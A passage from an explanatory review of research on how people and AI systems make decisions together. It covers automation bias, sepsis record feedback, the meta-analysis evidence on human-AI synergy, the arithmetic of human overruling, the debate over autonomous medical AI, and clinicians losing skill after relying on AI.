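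Recommendations lowered the criterion by 0.19 on their own and by 0.34 with an explanation. Evidence alone did not change it significantly. Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias", but people without AI were very reluctant to say "yes", with a criterion of about 1.16, so recommendations moved them closer to neutral. Whether the shift is harmful depends on how serious each kind of error is. A hospital screening for sepsis might welcome a lower threshold, but a police force identifying suspects should not.

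The criterion also fell between the training and test phases for people who received a recommendation, either alone or with an explanation. Something similar may happen over years at work. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) found that radiologists at first rejected 30% of the lung clots an AI reported, but only 12% by the second year. The rejection rate alone doesn't show whether they had learned that the AI was usually right or had begun to check it less carefully.

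### Feedback from sepsis records

Language models can also read a patient's record and point out what is missing from the care it describes. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and Quintero, 2026) reports a trial with 66 physicians in two emergency departments in San Diego. A language model checked records against SEP-1, a US government standard for treating severe sepsis. The researchers randomly assigned physicians to receive the model's feedback when a patient was discharged or to work as usual.

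Physicians who received feedback met the standard for 82.9% of their patients, compared with 70.1% in the other group. The estimated improvement was 13.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 23.4). Experts agreed with the model's verdict 92% of the time. Deaths within 30 days and admissions to intensive care did not differ significantly between the groups.

The feedback came too late to help the patient it concerned, so it could only change how the physician treated later patients or wrote up their care. The groups differed most on a requirement to give a set volume of fluid, which was not met for 13.2% of patients in the usual-care group and 1.7% in the feedback group. That gap is almost as large as the whole improvement, and this result depends heavily on what physicians write down, so better notes could explain much of the gain.

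With only 301 patients, the trial was also too small to show much about deaths. If about 15% had died, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would have been roughly 8 percentage points either way. A physician who rated the trial for McMaster University's evidence service pointed out that the participants knew which group they were in, which may have affected the patients they took on, and that the feedback group had 180 patients while the other had 121.

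### How selected information misleads

People can often check a recommendation against the facts on the screen, but nothing there shows them when a filter has removed the decisive fact. Suppose a program recommends the wrong action in 10% of cases and its users catch four in ten of those errors, so 6% of decisions go wrong. A filter that hides the decisive item in 7% of cases could do more damage if nobody notices the omission. Citigroup's alert filter hid the scale of the trader's mistake in this way in 2022.

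Summaries can fail in the same way, for example by dropping the qualifications from a company's results. They can also add false information. Wrongly stating that a patient has no allergies is worse than leaving allergies out, because a careful doctor may notice a blank and look it up. One surgeon in the trauma experiment worried that the display could emphasise the wrong finding or play down information that nobody had reported. Most of the others were less concerned about the information than about the recommendations, and one thought it should be "pretty objective". That confidence could make errors harder to catch.

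The way information is ordered and weighted can influence people as strongly as advice. For one house in the experiment by Le and colleagues, all the evidence shown supported a medium price, and there was strong evidence against a high one. Every participant who saw this display chose "medium" without receiving a recommendation, but the house had sold for a high price. When all the options start out equally likely, the model predicts the option with the largest total weight of evidence, so anyone who adds up the evidence will make the same mistake as the model.

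Showing evidence for several options helps people catch a model's errors mainly when the model is uncertain, because the evidence then looks mixed. It helps little when the model is confidently wrong. People then need information from outside the model, such as their own observations of the patient or a telephone call from a neighbouring grid company.

### When selected information has helped

The best evidence that selected information improves accuracy comes from cases where people received facts they did not already have, as the radiologists did with patient histories. Showing people the evidence for every option has also helped, but in a task without time pressure where the software was wrong half the time. Alarm rationalisation may help by making the critical item stand out, although the evidence from the simulated chemical plant is weak.

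The evidence that selected information saves time is weaker. It took people about as long to use as a recommendation in the house-price and trauma experiments, and much longer in the word puzzles. In all three, participants already had the relevant facts in front of them. Selecting information is more likely to save time when someone would otherwise have to search through years of notes or hundreds of alarms, provided they can trust the selection without repeating the search. None of these direct comparisons found that selected information made people both faster and more accurate than a recommendation.

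## When a person and a machine together beat either alone

Many of the studies described so far compared people who had software with people who did not. A person with software can outperform an unaided person and still do worse than the software alone. Researchers therefore distinguish between augmentation, in which person and machine together beat the person alone, and synergy, in which they beat the better of the two. Augmentation is enough to justify using the software in a hospital that must keep a nurse in charge. If the hospital could let the software decide, accuracy would be a reason to keep the nurse only if the pair achieved synergy.

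*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in the trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians with GPT-4 scored 76%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases. There are hints of synergy elsewhere, in triage, where nurses often agreed with TriageGO and did better than the tool, and in stock forecasts that combined analysts' judgement with a model's.

### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the largest collection of evidence, pooling 370 results from 106 experiments. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The effect size, Hedges' *g*, is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. A positive value means the pair did better.

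| Comparison | Average *g* (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Pair against person alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) |
| Pair against the better partner | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
| Pair against the better partner, where people beat the AI | 0.46 (0.28 to 0.66) |
| Pair against the better partner, where the AI beat people | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) |

On average, a person and a machine together did better than the person alone, but not better than whichever of the two did best alone. The estimated gain over the person alone may be too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that researchers had published favourable results more often.

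In one of the experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People recognised fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. They classified images of birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either achieved alone. Malone suggests in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that people who are better at a task than the AI are probably also better at knowing when to trust it. That is plausible, but the meta-analysis did not test it.

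The method is slightly biased against pairs because Vaccaro and colleagues used the same results to pick the better partner and to compare that partner with the pair. If two partners are about equally good, the one that scores higher has probably had some luck, and the pair has to beat that score.

In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the work between the person and the AI in advance. Their average effect was positive, at 0.22, but not significantly different from zero. The poor overall average is therefore mainly evidence against having people review every answer, and provides little evidence about other ways to share the work.

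The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023 and used much weaker AI than today's, so the averages are a poor guide to current systems. But the effect of pairing a person with a machine depended on which was better alone, and that pattern may well last. If it does, adding a person will lower accuracy on more tasks as AI improves.

Newer medical studies also have not clearly found that clinicians and AI together make better decisions than either alone. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 health-care studies, in which AI generally helped clinicians, but the pair outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, the diagnostic accuracy of physicians using the AI did not differ significantly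 from that of the AI alone. The odds ratio for a correct diagnosis was 1.24, with a confidence interval of 0.45 to 3.44, so either could be considerably better.

Pairing a person with a machine seems to work better for writing. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, health professionals rated texts about end-of-life care. An estimated 85% of ratings were high for AI drafts revised by physicians, compared with 65% for physicians' own texts and 53% for texts by the AI alone. A writer can keep the good parts of a draft and fix the rest, but someone deciding whether to admit a patient has to choose one answer.

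### The arithmetic of overruling

A person who reviews an AI's answers can correct its errors but can also overturn answers that were right. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *f* the share of its right answers that the person overturns, and *s* the share of its wrong answers that the person overturns. Let *r* be the share of those overturned wrong answers that the person replaces with the right one. Then

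accuracy of the pair = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*sr*.

Suppose a person reviewing an AI's answers overturns 5% of the right ones and half of the wrong ones, and replaces 80% of those overturned wrong answers with the right one. If the AI is right 70% of the time, the pair is right in 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 78.5% of cases. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the same person, reviewing just as carefully, lowers accuracy to 89.5%, because there are more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to correct.

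The person helps only as long as

*a* < *sr* / (*f* + *sr*),

which here is about 89%. With an AI that is 99% accurate, the pair would be right in only 94.5% of cases and make more than five times as many errors as the AI alone. To break even, the person could overturn no more than about one right answer in 250.

To raise accuracy from 73% to 90%, people in the bird experiment must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors, even if they never overturned a right answer. The radiologists whom Dratsch and colleagues misled with wrong suggestions did less well. In the main part of that experiment, 70% of the suggestions were right. Applying the formula to the results implies an accuracy of about 71% for the most experienced radiologists, barely better than the suggestions alone, and about 62% for the inexperienced ones, who would have done better to accept every suggestion.

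Better AI could also change the other numbers in the formula. Its remaining errors may be in harder cases, where people are less likely to notice them or know the right answer. But people may also learn to overturn fewer of the AI's right answers. A hospital would have to measure all three shares again after each major update, because results from an older model could be badly out of date.

One way around the problem is to have people review only some cases. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports that Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the study of 227 radiologists, has proposed that AI read the X-rays it is confident about and doctors read the rest. Doctors would see the AI's assessment only when they were unsure.

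Suppose the AI is 95% accurate on the four-fifths of X-rays where it is confident and 70% accurate on the rest, or 90% overall. If doctors read the rest instead and are 80% accurate on them, overall accuracy rises to 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%. Doctors would read only a fifth of the X-rays, but nobody would catch the AI's confident errors, which make up 4% of all cases.

### Feedback and explanations

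People might overrule AI more wisely if they could learn when it tends to be wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026; first posted in December 2025) re-examines the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. Only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after making their decisions. A typical experiment had one session with about 30 decisions and no feedback, which gave participants little chance to learn the AI's weaknesses.

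| Condition | Synergy, *g* (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Feedback | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |
| Explanations with feedback | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

The results suggest that feedback helps, especially when the AI also explains its answers. An explanation may persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and feedback lets them find out which explanations to believe. But none of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so other differences between them could be responsible. The figure for explanations with feedback is based on only 24 results, and its interval includes zero.

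Participants usually received this feedback immediately after every decision, which triage nurses and grid operators rarely do. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that delayed or unreliable feedback makes learning harder, so any benefit would probably be smaller in these jobs.

Adding an explanation to AI advice has improved people's performance only slightly. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies of classification tasks. People given AI advice with an explanation did better than people without any support by 0.52 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76), but better than people given the same kind of advice without an explanation by only 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16). If individual scores had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the explanation would add less than one percentage point.

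Even that may overstate the benefit, which was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias but only 0.05, and not significant, in those with a low risk. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Haag left out studies that gave explanations only after a decision, to help people with the next one, so explanations may still be useful for teaching.

### The case for AI alone

In August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that people should expect to leave some of these decisions to AI. Their essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, says that AI alone is likely to give better care than physicians, with or without AI, in "cognitive medical functions" such as diagnosis and choosing tests. They expect such AI to be ready for some, and maybe many, medical workflows by 2030.

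Their case rests partly on the finding by Vaccaro and colleagues that people lower accuracy when the AI is better than they are, and partly on evidence that AI already is better. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists several of their examples. OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. A Microsoft system was right about four times as often as physicians on 56 difficult cases, although the physicians worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. In a randomised trial, people with diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

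Emanuel and colleagues concede that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases. Two of them also have a financial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI health company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. The American Medical Association, which takes the other side, represents the doctors whose role is in question. Its chief executive, John Whyte, said that "physicians have to be in the loop" because health care is delivered to people (Axios, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). In October the association and five specialty societies objected to claims that AI is better informed than doctors (Littrell, *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed*, 2026).

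The physician Sumant Ranji raises a more specific objection. Hospitals have often improved something they could measure without making patients healthier, and in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, he warns that tests of AI could repeat the mistake. In a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics, a language model improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. The trial tested clinicians with AI, so it doesn't show that AI alone would fail, but it does show why a high score for diagnosis is not enough to establish that patients benefit.

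### What average accuracy leaves out

Accuracy gives every error the same weight. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person who lowers average accuracy may still be worth keeping if they prevent rare, very harmful errors. Suppose an AI makes ordinary errors in 5% of cases, each causing 1 unit of harm, and disastrous ones in 0.1%, each causing 500. The average harm is 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55 units per case. If adding a person raises ordinary errors to 7% but cuts disastrous ones to 0.02%, the average harm falls to 0.07 + 0.1 = 0.17, even though accuracy falls from about 95% to 93%.

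Disasters are also hard to detect in small studies. If none occurs in *n* independent cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 cases without a disaster, but the diagnostic tests in the *JAMA* debate used a few hundred at most.

The argument works only if the person catches the disasters, which the Citigroup trader failed to do in 2022. A person helps most when the warning sign, such as a patient's grey skin, is missing from the data.

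Accountability is another reason to keep a person in charge, but that person's legal position is still unclear. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that a clinician could be liable for following a wrong recommendation and also for rejecting a right one. The review cites an opinion article reporting that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. Someone has to answer for harm to a patient, but it need not be the person who clicked "accept". Blaming that person does little to make the next patient safer if they had no time to check the output. A hospital or developer could take responsibility for a system that works alone, though the rules would have to provide for this.

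### Skill when the system is down

Someone also has to do the work when the software fails, and people who rely on software may lose the ability to manage without it. The best-known evidence comes from Poland, where endoscopists began to use AI that highlights possible adenomas, a type of precancerous growth, during colonoscopies. Each had performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies, according to *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026). They found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it in the three months afterwards.

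Other changes could explain the drop. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier, as clinical AI researcher Venet Osmani suggested in a comment that Science Media Centre Spain (2025) republished. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the patients differed between the two periods. It also reports that detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill.

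A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 endoscopists who performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
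| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after using the AI differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced group, however, the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%, so a loss almost as large as the Polish one remains possible. These doctors also gained nothing from the AI while they had it, and may never have relied on it.

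The trials also measured different things. Doctors in Norway had stopped using the AI altogether, while those in Poland were still using it for other patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear some time after doctors stop using the AI. The Polish situation is more relevant to a hospital worried about a computer failure, because staff would lose the software suddenly while still used to it.

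*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines loss of skill by comparing the decisions people make unaided after a period of using an algorithm with those they would have made if they had never used it. Estimating this properly requires a similar group of people who never get the algorithm, and neither colonoscopy study had one.

Evidence from other work varies in quality. Lenharo describes a randomised trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a coding task. Those with an AI assistant later scored 50% on a quiz about the task, and the others scored 67%. This is good evidence that AI can get in the way of learning, but it doesn't show that experts forget what they already know. More direct evidence of that comes from a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When it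 was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked an AI for help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone, but weaker players may have been more likely to ask.

Some skills may not be worth keeping. The surgeon Nabil Chehade once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. He now says that better technology has made open surgery unnecessary for many complications (Tanner, 2026, *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*). His example is less reassuring for triage, because patients keep arriving when the computers are down.

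Emanuel and colleagues expect loss of skill to widen AI's lead over physicians. Keeping a person in the loop does not prevent this loss if that person only approves answers. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that giving people feedback on how they used a language model made them less likely to leave the thinking to it. But there is no evidence yet that such designs leave people more capable than those who work without AI.

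Regular practice without the software can maintain nurses' skill, but practising on real patients can lower accuracy more than it raises it. Suppose the AI is 95% accurate, a practised nurse 85% and an unpractised one 75%, and the system is down 1% of the time. Practice then raises accuracy by 10 points during failures, or 0.1 points on average. But if nurses practised by handling a tenth of patients unaided, accuracy for those patients would fall by 10 points, or 1 point on average. Practising on old cases avoids that loss, and because the outcomes are known, nurses would also get the prompt feedback that live triage rarely provides.
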